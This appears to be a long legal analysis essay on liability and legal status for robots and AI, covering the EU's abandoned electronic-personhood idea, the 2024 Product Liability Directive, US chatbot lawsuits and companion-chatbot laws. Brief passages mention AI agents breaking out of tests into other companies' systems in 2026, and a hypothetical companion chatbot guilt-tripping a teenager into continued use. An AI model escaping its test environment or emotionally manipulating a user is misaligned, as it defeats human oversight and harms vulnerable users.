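The best argument for some kind of status comes from cases where nobody can be identified as liable under the existing rules. In recital AF, the Parliament predicted that the traditional rules would fail in this way when a robot took autonomous decisions. Nevejans identified who should pay in many such cases: the programmer of an added application if it caused the damage, the producer for design faults, and the user or owner for harm done in use or while the robot was still learning. But she conceded that the cause might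 be hard to establish when a robot learned by itself.

Horst Eidenmüller, a law professor at Oxford, argued in *The Rise of Robots and the Law of Humans* (2017) that if a society's laws are fundamentally utilitarian, meaning that they aim at the best overall consequences, it should before long let smart robots own property, make contracts and have legal personality. The case against rests on what machines are and what it means to be human. This explains why the two sides in the Parliament talked past each other. Arguing that robots have no soul will not persuade a member who sees personality as a way to compensate victims, nor will an insurance scheme persuade one who sees it as recognition of human worth.

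Ugo Pagallo, an Italian legal philosopher, took a middle position in *Vital, Sophia, and Co.* (2018). He rules out full legal personhood for robots for the foreseeable future, but wants lawmakers to consider new forms of legal agency for them in contract and business law. In earlier work he drew on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master let a slave use for trade. People who did business with the slave could generally claim against the master, but only up to the value of the fund, which gave both sides some protection.

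Pagallo's argument from the Roman device supports a limited fund for contracts, but gives much less support to one for accidents, which were the Parliament's main concern. A supplier who negotiates with a purchasing robot can ask about its fund beforehand, and refuse to deal or charge a higher price if the fund is too small. Option (e), the public register, would have made this easy. The neighbour whose stock burned never chose to deal with the courier company's robot and had no chance to ask about its fund.

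The law tolerates the same problem with companies. Someone can set up a one-person company, run a risky business through it and lose only what they put in. In return, companies must have directors with duties of their own, many have to publish accounts, and in extreme cases courts can disregard the company and pursue its owners. An electronic person would need equivalents of all these controls. A courier company that wants to separate the risks of its robots from the rest of its business can already set up a subsidiary to own them, subject to the same controls. The comparison shows that electronic persons are legally possible, but it weakens the case that anyone needs them.

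### How the EU dropped the idea

The Commission was cautious from the start. Carlos Moedas, the commissioner who spoke in the plenary debate, did not endorse electronic persons. He listed EU laws that already applied to robots, said the Commission was reviewing its product liability rules, and asked for more consultation before any conclusion about new legislation. In May 2017 the Commission also rejected the Parliament's idea of a European robotics agency, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles.

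An expert group on liability appointed by the Commission concluded in its 2019 report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*, that autonomous systems do not need legal personality for the purposes of liability. It reasoned that harm from even fully autonomous technology can generally be traced to risks that existing persons or companies created, and that where it can't, placing new duties on people is better than creating a new kind of legal person.

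The experts used a driverless car to test the alternative. If the car alone were liable, somebody would have to pay its insurance premiums or give it assets. If the insurance or assets were too small, victims would seek compensation from the people who profited from the car. If they were large enough to match existing compensation, the car's legal personality would be a formality. This is a better argument than the open letter's because it does not depend on robots being primitive.

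The group kept the Parliament's other concerns. It recommended strict liability for operators of technologies that are used in public spaces and can typically cause significant harm. This liability depends mainly on a technology's power to cause harm, combined with the public's exposure to it. It would cover a driverless bus but not a robot vacuum cleaner in a private flat, although both choose their own routes.

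On 20 October 2020 the Parliament dropped the idea in a resolution on civil liability for AI, passed by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions. It reasoned that AI systems do not need legal personality because the harm they cause is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It proposed strict liability for the operators of high-risk systems, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain other losses.

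In the 2020 scheme, autonomy would still help determine whether a system was high-risk, along with the severity and likelihood of the possible harm and the context of use. But the Parliament also proposed that operators of high-risk systems should not escape liability by arguing that the system's autonomous activity caused the harm. In the 2016 draft, a robot's autonomy had been a reason to hold the people around it less responsible.

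The Commission never proposed a law on electronic persons. Instead, the EU revised its Product Liability Directive, which keeps liability with manufacturers and others in the supply chain.

### Personhood for what a machine is, and personhood because it is useful

Chesterman's distinction between inherent and practical reasons for legal personality, mentioned earlier, makes it possible to say which trigger an electronic person would need.

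If a machine is to be granted legal status because of what it is, the criterion has to be evidence of something that matters morally, such as the capacity to suffer or to have interests. Nevejans accepted that people would have to respect the basic rights of a conscious machine, but noted that consciousness is already difficult to prove in human beings. Human resemblance is poor evidence because a designer can add it, and so is autonomy, because even a robot vacuum cleaner has a fair amount of it. The European Parliament's criterion was never suitable for identifying moral status, so the objection that robots lack feelings had little bearing on it.

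If legal personhood is granted because it is useful, the entity may need no special nature. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, with two human representatives to speak for it, partly to settle a long-standing claim by the Māori people of the river. The river neither resembles a human being nor makes decisions. A company becomes a legal person when someone registers it and accepts the conditions, however simple or sophisticated the company is. A useful electronic person would likewise be created by registration, with a named representative and enough funding, and the robot's autonomy would at most be a reason to make registration available.

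Some American states have closed off both routes. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. A 2024 Utah law bars government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood in AI, land, bodies of water, plants and animals. The lists suggest that legislators were at least as concerned about personhood for nature as for machines. Both laws cover all AI, so neither human resemblance nor autonomy makes any difference.

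These laws settle the question of status but leave the other three questions open. Someone harmed by an AI agent in Idaho still needs to know whether to sue its developer or its user. The laws also don't clearly prevent software from acting through a legal person such as a company. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that someone could form a limited liability company, bind it by contract to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw as its last member, leaving the program to run a company that is a legal person. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would address part of this by barring AI systems from serving as company directors or officers. It would also deny them personhood.

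Current proposals try to separate the duties and rights that come with legal personhood. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights or personhood. Developers would have to design agents that refuse to break the law. An agent's duties would depend on its capabilities, since only a system that can understand a legal duty and act on it can comply. The people behind an agent could still be liable, and its duties would do little to shield them because they would not reduce anyone's liability.

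By contrast, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) letting advanced AI systems with their own goals make contracts, hold property and bring certain claims. They argue that an AI with something to lose would have a reason to cooperate with people instead of fighting them. This argument rests on the usefulness of the rights and doesn't require the system to be conscious, but the system must have stable goals and respond to incentives, which is much harder to establish than autonomy. The rights would also let such systems accumulate wealth, which would give them more power to cause harm.

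Neither the expert group nor the Idaho legislature had to deal with an agent with no traceable owner, such as one that pays for its own server from an anonymous account after its creator has abandoned it. Its victims would have nobody to sue, so Mamikins's argument about compensation is strongest here. But declaring the agent a person would not give it any money to compensate them. Requiring server companies to refuse unregistered agents, and making insurance compulsory for registered ones, would do more for the victims, and options (a) and (e) already included most of that.

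## How does product liability law now treat machines that act on their own?

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) kept manufacturers liable and made it easier for injured people to win claims against them, instead of creating electronic persons. Directive 2024/2853 replaces rules from 1985 and requires manufacturers to compensate people for damage that their defective products cause, even if nobody was careless.

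Member states must apply the directive from 9 December 2026, to products that first reach the EU market or go into service after 8 December. The original text applied the old rules to products launched before 9 December and the new rules to those launched after it, so a robot launched on that day would have fallen under neither. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May. Machines sold earlier stay under the 1985 rules, unless a later change is large enough that the law treats the machine as a new product.

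Each of the 27 member states has to write a directive into its own law, and most are late. In late summer 2026, *EU Product Liability Directive* (Reed Smith, 2026) listed three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with a draft, seven at an earlier stage and five with no visible progress. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany passed its law in October and that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. So at least four states are ready, and a few more may have finished during the autumn. In the rest, people will have to sue under existing national law, which judges must read in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

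### Every machine is a product

Article 4 defines a product as any movable thing, including software. Software qualifies whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and whether or not the customer pays for it, as long as the supplier acts commercially. The developer of an AI system is a manufacturer.

The silicone hotel greeter, the robot vacuum cleaner and the remotely driven excavator are therefore all products, in the same sense as a glass bottle. People harmed by a machine can claim without anyone measuring its autonomy or deciding whether it looks human. A maker also gains nothing under product liability law by fitting a blank visor in place of a face, or by adding or removing an employee who approves the machine's decisions.

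The directive does not treat information as a product, so it does not cover bad advice in an e-book. It also does not cover services as such, but a digital service counts as part of a product if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer controls it. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a voice assistant that operates household appliances. People who write free and open-source software outside any business are exempt, but a company that builds such software into a robot is liable for its defects.

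### Learning and the meaning of "defective"

An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider all the circumstances, including those listed in Article 7, such as the product's design, its foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after it goes on sale.

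Recital 32 explains the directive's reference to learning. The public can expect manufacturers to design software that does not become dangerous, so a company that designs a machine capable of unexpected behavior is still liable if that behavior hurts somebody. Calo worried that emergence would cause victims to lose cases in which they had to show that the maker should have foreseen the accident. The directive does not require them to show this.

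It is less clear how far the recital goes. Article 7, the binding part, lists learning only as one of the circumstances to consider in deciding whether a product is defective, whereas the recital alone would make the manufacturer liable for any harm a learning machine causes. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner learns to clean the hall at seven in the morning, and a guest trips over it on the first day. Even if nobody foresaw this, a court could find that a slow, noisy machine in a hallway is as safe as the public expects. Courts will probably look for behaviour that was unsafe as well as unexpected.

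Human resemblance can also affect the defect test, although the directive never mentions it, because courts must consider how the maker presents the product. A company that gives its robot a soothing voice and sells it as a carer probably raises the level of safety people can expect from the robot. It can't then lower that level with a long list of warnings, since warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe.

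### Updates and the ten-year limit

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, and that cause was within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer has control for as long as it can send updates.

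Suppose a robot lawnmower is safe in 2027, but an update in 2029 makes it worse at recognizing bare feet. The maker is liable for the injuries that follow. It is also liable if a hacker exploits a weakness the maker should have patched. If the maker sent out the patch and the owner never installed it, a court may reduce or deny the owner's compensation. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to provide updates, but a maker risks liability if it can still send them and doesn't.

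Claims expire ten years after the product goes on sale, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to emerge. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, and under recital 40 an AI system's continuous learning can count as such a modification. A machine that keeps changing could expose its maker to claims for much longer than one that stays the same. However, where safety law sets no other threshold, a change is substantial only if the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee it. A maker could try to avoid a new period by using that assessment to describe, in very general terms, everything the machine might learn to do.

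### Proof when nobody can explain the machine

Someone hurt by a learning machine may not know why it acted as it did, while its manufacturer has the records. Article 9 therefore lets a person with a plausible claim ask the court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence. This can include documents the manufacturer has to compile for the purpose. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

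Article 10 then allows several presumptions, which the manufacturer can try to rebut. Courts presume a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, as when a bottle explodes. A robot without the activity log required by law would fall under the rule on safety requirements. Once a defect is established, courts presume that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage.

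The presumption that matters most for AI applies where technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or a causal link, is likely. If an expert puts the chance that a defect caused a fall at 60%, the claimant would ordinarily lose in a country whose courts require near certainty, but could win under the presumption. She must explain why proof is so difficult, but not how the AI system works.

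Victims get this help with proof because of complexity, which is not one of the four features this debate usually focuses on. Machine learning counts towards complexity, but so does the link between a medicine and an illness. A diagnostic program that only advises a doctor has little autonomy but may well qualify, while a simple robot that follows fixed rules all night without supervision may not. That seems right, since victims need help with proof when a machine is hard to understand, whether or not anyone was supervising it.

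Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than the directive's "excessive difficulties", according to Reed Smith. The firm doubts whether the directive allows this, because states generally may not be more generous to claimants than the directive is.

They also differ on the development risk defence, which lets a manufacturer avoid liability by proving that science at the time could not have discovered the defect. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that most states with published laws or drafts keep this defence, but Finland's draft has none.

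The defence could matter a great deal for learning machines, depending on how courts describe the defect. If they describe it as the particular habit that a robot picked up, the maker can argue that no test could have revealed it. But the defence fails if the defect is a design that lets the robot pick up dangerous habits, because that risk has been known for years. Recital 32 points towards the broader description, because it bases liability on the decision to build a machine that can behave unexpectedly.

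### What the directive leaves out

Only human beings can claim under the directive, and not for property they use exclusively for work. In the earlier example, the neighbour who lost €400,000 of stock to a courier company's burning robot would get nothing under the directive and would have to rely on national law. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes and damage to the defective product itself. It does not cover privacy violations or discrimination on their own, or pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from an injury or from damage to property or data.

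Under the directive, a product's makers and suppliers can be liable, but its users cannot. The directive does not include the strict liability for operators that the Commission's expert group had recommended. If a courier company buys robots that are not defective and sends them out on icy pavements, its liability for any resulting harm depends on national law.

The directive is generous about the harms it does cover. States may not cap a manufacturer's liability, whereas the Parliament's 2017 resolution had suggested limiting the liability of those who paid into a fund. The directive also removes the old €500 threshold for property damage.

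### A home humanoid breaks a wrist

Suppose Elena, who is 78, buys a humanoid robot in spring 2027 to help her at home. Over several months the robot learns that she gets out of her chair faster if it pulls harder. One morning it pulls so hard that it breaks her wrist.

The robot and its control software are both products. Elena has a good case that the robot was defective. The court must consider the needs of the people a product is for, and the public can expect a machine meant for older people to limit its force. The maker cannot defend itself by saying that the robot learned to pull harder on its own, because the software remained under the maker's control. If the maker refuses to hand over the robot's records of the force it used, the court will presume a defect.

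Elena's damage includes her medical costs and any lost income. National law determines whether she also receives money for pain. Causation should be easy to prove, because a broken wrist is a typical result of pulling too hard. The maker might blame her fragile bones, but it designed the robot for people with fragile bones.

If the maker is based outside the EU, Elena can also sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, she can sue the company that stored and dispatched the robot. If she can find none of these, she can ask the shop to name its supplier, and the shop becomes liable if it doesn't answer within a month. Her claim should succeed, and the result would be the same if the robot were a padded arm on wheels.

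Elena's claim could be harder if the robot had been less autonomous. Suppose an employee of the maker had been steering it remotely and misjudged the pull. The maker could argue that the robot worked perfectly and that the accident was a mistake in a service, which national law on careless employees would govern. Elena could answer that remote control was a digital service built into the product, or that a safe robot would not have pulled that hard, whoever was steering. The second answer is probably better because it does not depend on how the court classifies the employee's work.

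### A chatbot and a diagnosed depression

Suppose Tom, who is 19, talks to a companion chatbot for several hours every day. When he tries to stop, it tells him how lonely it will be. After eight months, a psychiatrist diagnoses him with severe depression.

The chatbot's maker will probably argue that Tom's complaint is about words, and that information is not a product. But the directive names AI systems as software, and Tom can say that the fault lies in how the company designed the system to respond to someone who wants to leave. Unlike an e-book, a chatbot can choose its next sentence to keep a particular user from leaving. Tom's argument looks stronger, but no court has had the chance to apply the new text to a chatbot.

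To prove a defect, Tom has to show that the public can expect an AI companion not to pressure its users. Using it for hours is foreseeable, and labeling it as AI does not make it safe. If a court ordered the company to disclose its internal tests, they might show that the company knew how such pressure in its messages affected heavy users.

He needs the diagnosis because psychological harm counts only if it is medically recognised. Recital 21 also describes it as medically certified harm that affects a person's general health and could require treatment. Sadness when a conversation ends, which warm chatbots increased in the British trial described earlier, would not be enough. The Dutch draft law does not expressly require medical recognition, as Freeman and colleagues point out, so a claimant there might try to recover for less serious harm.

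Causation is the weakest part of Tom's case. Courts can presume it from the type of damage only if similar cases show that this defect typically leads to this illness, and few such cases exist. He can also ask the court to presume causation because the case is complex, but he must still show that the chatbot was a likely cause. The company's experts will cite the same British trial, which found no difference in emotional health after a month. Tom's experts will reply that the trial studied adults, and for ten minutes a day at most.

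The company may also argue that Tom was already unwell, or that his parents' divorce caused his depression. The directive prevents a company from reducing its liability because a third party's act contributed to the damage, but it leaves much of the law on multiple causes to the member states. If the app's developer used another company's model and that model was itself defective, Tom could sue that company too. He might win, but a similar claimant with an earlier episode of depression could easily lose.

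### A purchasing agent pays a fraudster

Suppose Jonas gives an AI agent access to his bank account so it can buy things for him. The agent finds a cheap camera on a fake website and pays €4,000 to the fraudster who runs the site.

Most of Jonas's claim is easier to make than Tom's. The agent is software, so it is a product, and one that can't spot a crude fake shop may well be less safe than the public can expect. Jonas knows which company sold him the agent. The agent's log shows which page it read and when it paid, so no expert is needed to explain how the money left his account.

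But his claim fails because his loss is purely economic. Nobody was hurt and no property was destroyed. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) draws the same conclusion about money that agents lose. It also reports that the bank JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear such losses themselves.

If the agent had instead deleted the only copy of Jonas's family photographs, he could have claimed the cost of restoring them. To recover the €4,000, he has to rely on his contract with the agent's seller, payment law or a negligence claim, and the directive's ban on clauses that exclude liability does not help him with those. Yet in Schuett's comparison, access to money distinguishes the dangerous virtual assistant from the harmless one. The directive fully covers injuries caused by a machine with a strong arm, but not money lost when a machine empties an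 account.

### The rise and fall of the AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022 on the same day as the new product liability rules, would have covered part of this gap. It would have applied to claims under national law against people who had been careless, including makers, operators and professional users, but would not have made anyone liable without fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Once a claimant had shown carelessness, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that it had led to the AI system's harmful output. Companies as well as individuals could have claimed for any damage that national law compensates, which in some countries includes financial loss.

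The European Parliament never agreed on the proposed AI liability directive. Its consumer protection committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports that a liberal member called it "profoundly unnecessary", saying that nobody knew of a case that existing law did not cover. Axel Voss, the German centre-right member in charge of the file, replied that the EU had 27 different liability laws and that one set of rules would be simpler for companies.

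In February 2025 the Commission decided to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, citing a lack of agreement and calls for simpler digital rules (Sasdelli, *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*). The withdrawal became official that October. Around the time of the announcement, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen defended the AI Act as a single set of safety rules in place of 27 national ones (IAPP, *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*). Voss was making the same argument for a single set of liability rules.

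Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI* reports that Voss and Benifei, an Italian social democrat, asked the Commission to bring the proposal back in a later digital simplification package. A member of Voss's staff gave two practical reasons in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive*: the law would not require companies to change how they design AI, and insurance already covers 85% of the products and services sold in the EU. That figure may make the extra cost look too small, since insurers that cover ordinary products have little experience with AI agents.

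### The October 2026 debate

AI liability came up again after AI agents broke out of tests and got into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the parties that normally support von der Leyen disagreed about it in the European Parliament on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese social democrat, called the withdrawal of the directive "a big mistake" and wanted it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes in a house, nobody calls it innovative and people hold its manufacturer liable.

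The product liability directive already treats the maker of a chatbot like the maker of a phone charger, so Van Sparrentak's comparison is not a good argument for a new law. The gap is in cases unlike an exploding charger, such as lost money, damage to a business or harm during testing. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service, and a company that is still testing a model may be able to prove this. Her demand that a new act cover testing and development was more useful.

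Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, argued against new rules. She said the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force, and accused the Greens and social democrats of living on a different planet. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had repeatedly said a week earlier that the Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

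The AI Act does not compensate anyone, though it may well prevent accidents, and it is reasonable to see how it works before adding to it. If the Commission fines a company for an unsafe agent, the fine does not repay Jonas's €4,000 or compensate a business whose systems the agent damaged. Both have to prove carelessness under one of 27 national laws, without the help with evidence that Elena and Tom receive. Opponents of a new law would have to show that such claimants can win in practice.

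The disagreement does not split neatly along party lines. In Jahangir's interview, Risto Uuk, who works on European policy at the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, counted Voss among the members who saw gaps in the law, although Voss belongs to the same political group as Kokalari. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves. Unlike the product liability directive, such a framework would apply based on what a model can do, so it would need a reliable test of capability.

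### Is a chatbot a product in the United States?

American courts still disagree about whether software is a product, a question that Article 4 settles for the EU. American product liability is mostly state law made by judges. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law, defines a product as tangible property sold for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, can count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property.

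Software fits this definition badly. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. The court suggested in passing that software might be a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued over an algorithm that New Jersey judges used in deciding whom to release before trial, after a man released under that system allegedly killed her son. Another appeals court ruled that the algorithm was not a product.

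The best-known chatbot case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge, refused to dismiss most of the case. She held that the app was a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for her claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Conway also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution.

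The distinction is close to the EU's line between software and information, and it raises a similar problem, because a company designs a chatbot largely by deciding what kinds of things it will say. If a character begs a teenager not to leave, a lawyer can describe that as either a design choice or expression. On either side of the Atlantic, Tom would have to persuade a court that it was a design choice.

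Conway ruled early in the case, when she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and other judges do not have to follow her ruling. In January 2026 the parties disclosed that they had agreed to settle, so no jury or appeals court decided whether the app was defective. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, brought similar product claims against OpenAI in a California court in August 2025.

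Jonas would probably do no better in America than in Europe, because the limits on compensation for economic loss that Calo described generally apply there too. Elena's claim would be ordinary, since nobody doubts that a robot is a product.

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products nationwide. People could sue developers in federal court for defective design or for failing to warn users, and the federal and state governments could sue too. Under the bill, a court would have to decide whether a program is AI before hearing the claim. European courts don't have to do this because the EU directive covers all software.

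A bill that Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator, introduced in June 2025 would go the other way. Her RISE Act would protect AI developers from many lawsuits when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided that the developers publish information about how the systems work. Congress passed neither bill in 2025. Under the Lummis bill, liability would depend partly on whether a trained person stands between the machine and the victim, a test closer to autonomy than anything in the EU directive. The protection makes sense if a doctor checks the system's advice, but much less if she approves 200 recommendations a day, as the manager did with the invoices.

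## What triggers the rules on social robots and companion chatbots?

Product liability law does not depend on how human a machine seems, but recent laws on companion chatbots use human resemblance as part of their trigger. The best known is California's Senate Bill 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025.

### The parts of California's definition

The text of SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a "natural language interface", so people must be able to use it by talking or typing in ordinary words. The rest of the definition has four parts:

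- The system gives "adaptive, human-like responses".
- It is "capable of meeting a user's social needs".
- It exhibits "anthropomorphic features".
- It is able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

The words "adaptive, human-like responses" exclude machines that follow a script, such as the silicone hotel greeter or a phone menu with five options, but almost nothing built on a modern language model.

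"Social needs" is a harder phrase to apply. A coalition of trade groups, including the technology association TechNet, asked whether a chatbot that conducts mock job interviews meets a user's social needs. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered with the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs in *Companion chatbots* (2025), its analysis of a July 2025 draft with the same wording. In Maslow's theory, social needs are the drive to belong, which people usually satisfy through friends, partners and family. A mock interview would not normally count. The committee added that the bill covers a chatbot "designed or used" in a way that begins to fulfil those needs. The statute's word, "capable", is broader because a program can be capable of keeping someone company even if nobody has designed or used it for that.

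The statute doesn't define "anthropomorphic features", which could include a name, a voice or a claim to have feelings. It also doesn't make clear whether a chatbot must have them to be covered. It says a chatbot meets social needs "including by" exhibiting such features and being able to sustain a relationship. A court could treat both as requirements, or as examples of how a chatbot might meet those needs. If they are only examples, a plain program with no persona could qualify because lonely people find it good company. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) treats both as parts of the definition, which is the more natural reading.

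The trade groups also asked whether drawing on earlier queries is enough to make a model able to sustain a relationship. The committee replied that remembering past conversations is basic to how real relationships develop. But the statute does not mention memory, and in the British trial described earlier, access to past chats hardly changed how attached people became. A definition that required memory would have left out some of the chatbots that people became attached to.

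So the trigger combines human resemblance with capability. Autonomy appears only in the statute's definition of AI, where it excludes few systems. The law does not measure a machine's power to cause harm, but the capacity to meet someone's social needs is a rough proxy for one form of that power, influence over the user.

### Exclusions and duties

SB 243 excludes three kinds of system that might otherwise meet the definition:

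- bots used only for customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance;
- bots in video games that can talk only about the game, and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- stand-alone speakers that act as voice assistants, if they do not sustain a relationship across interactions or produce outputs likely to elicit emotional responses.

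The July draft had excluded only customer service bots.

The operator, whoever makes the chatbot available to Californians, must maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, the operator must disclose that it isn't. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose this even if no one would be misled, repeat the disclosure and suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

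The July draft also required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the chatbot more. The committee's example was an unsolicited "I miss you". The final act dropped that rule, although emotional language has the best-supported effect on attachment. The act relies heavily on reminders that the chatbot is a machine, which most users already know.

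California added stronger duties a year later with SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. *Companion chatbots* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records a Senate vote of 39 to 0. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Developers must also assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The summary on LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists changes to the section on duties but not the one on definitions, so the 2025 definition apparently still applies.

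### New York's two definitions

New York passed an AI companion law some months before California did, and the law has applied since 5 November 2025. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* (Public.Law) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions and preferences to personalize the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The law joins these conditions with "and", so a chatbot that never asks an unprompted question about emotions is not a companion, even if it replies warmly.

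The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) describes three models for defining companion chatbots. California's definition depends on what a system can do, and New York's on how it behaves. The proposed federal GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, depends on whether a company designed or marketed the system to simulate companionship.

The choice of definition affects how easily a company can avoid the category. Under an intent-based definition, it could delete the word "companion" from its advertising and describe the same product as a writing assistant. Under New York's 2025 definition, it could instruct the chatbot to stop asking how people feel, which would at least remove a behavior that worried lawmakers. A capability-based definition is the hardest to avoid, because the company would have to make the chatbot unable to act as a companion. For the same reason,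 it covers the largest number of harmless products.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) applies to any "covered AI companion", meaning a generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". Despite the name, the system doesn't need human-like features or the capacity for a relationship, so a chatbot that only explains algebra is covered unless an exclusion applies.

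Human resemblance instead appears in the law's list of twelve "unsafe" features that operators may not provide to minors. Several are outputs suggesting that the chatbot is human, is alive, experiences emotions, holds personal opinions, or has a personal or professional relationship with the user. Others concern manipulation, such as flattery, encouraging secrecy, and unprompted questions about the user's emotions. The chatbot may not use personal or health information that the minor shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The list also includes sexually explicit content and the promotion of suicide or self-harm, which would be dangerous even from a machine with no human likeness.

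Some of these bans are broad enough to cover ordinary teaching. Suppose a fifteen-year-old asks a chatbot to play Napoleon and answer questions about the retreat from Moscow. The law bans outputs suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional human character, so this history exercise could be a violation. The chatbot might also tell the student "I find your second paragraph more convincing" about an essay, which is arguably a personal opinion. Levy quotes Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." The attorney general can write rules that narrow the problem, but until then companies have good reason to be cautious, because penalties run up to $25,000 per violation.

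The law also affects adults indirectly. An operator may provide the twelve features only after using an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor, and a user's own claim to be an adult is not enough. A company that doesn't want to check ages would have to give every user in New York a chatbot without those features.

### China and the European Union

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published China's final rules, the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*, on 10 April 2026, with effect from 15 July (Latham & Watkins, 2026). According to *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026), the rules cover services offered to the public in China that simulate human traits such as personality and thinking and also provide sustained emotional interaction.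 Human resemblance alone is therefore not enough, despite the name of the rules, and a translation app with a cheerful cartoon face should fall outside them.

China's measures limit how models behave and make providers liable for breaches, as Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. The Cyberspace Administration's December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use and to get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor.

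The EU has no category for companion chatbots. Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI no later than the first interaction, and this duty covers an airline's booking assistant as well as a companion chatbot. Article 50 does not require reminders, so someone who has talked to the same chatbot every night for a year may have been told only once.

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit people's vulnerability due to their age, disability, or social or economic situation. In both cases, the ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The system need not resemble a human, so an interface with no personality could break the rule, and a chatbot's human-like warmth is not enough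 to break it.

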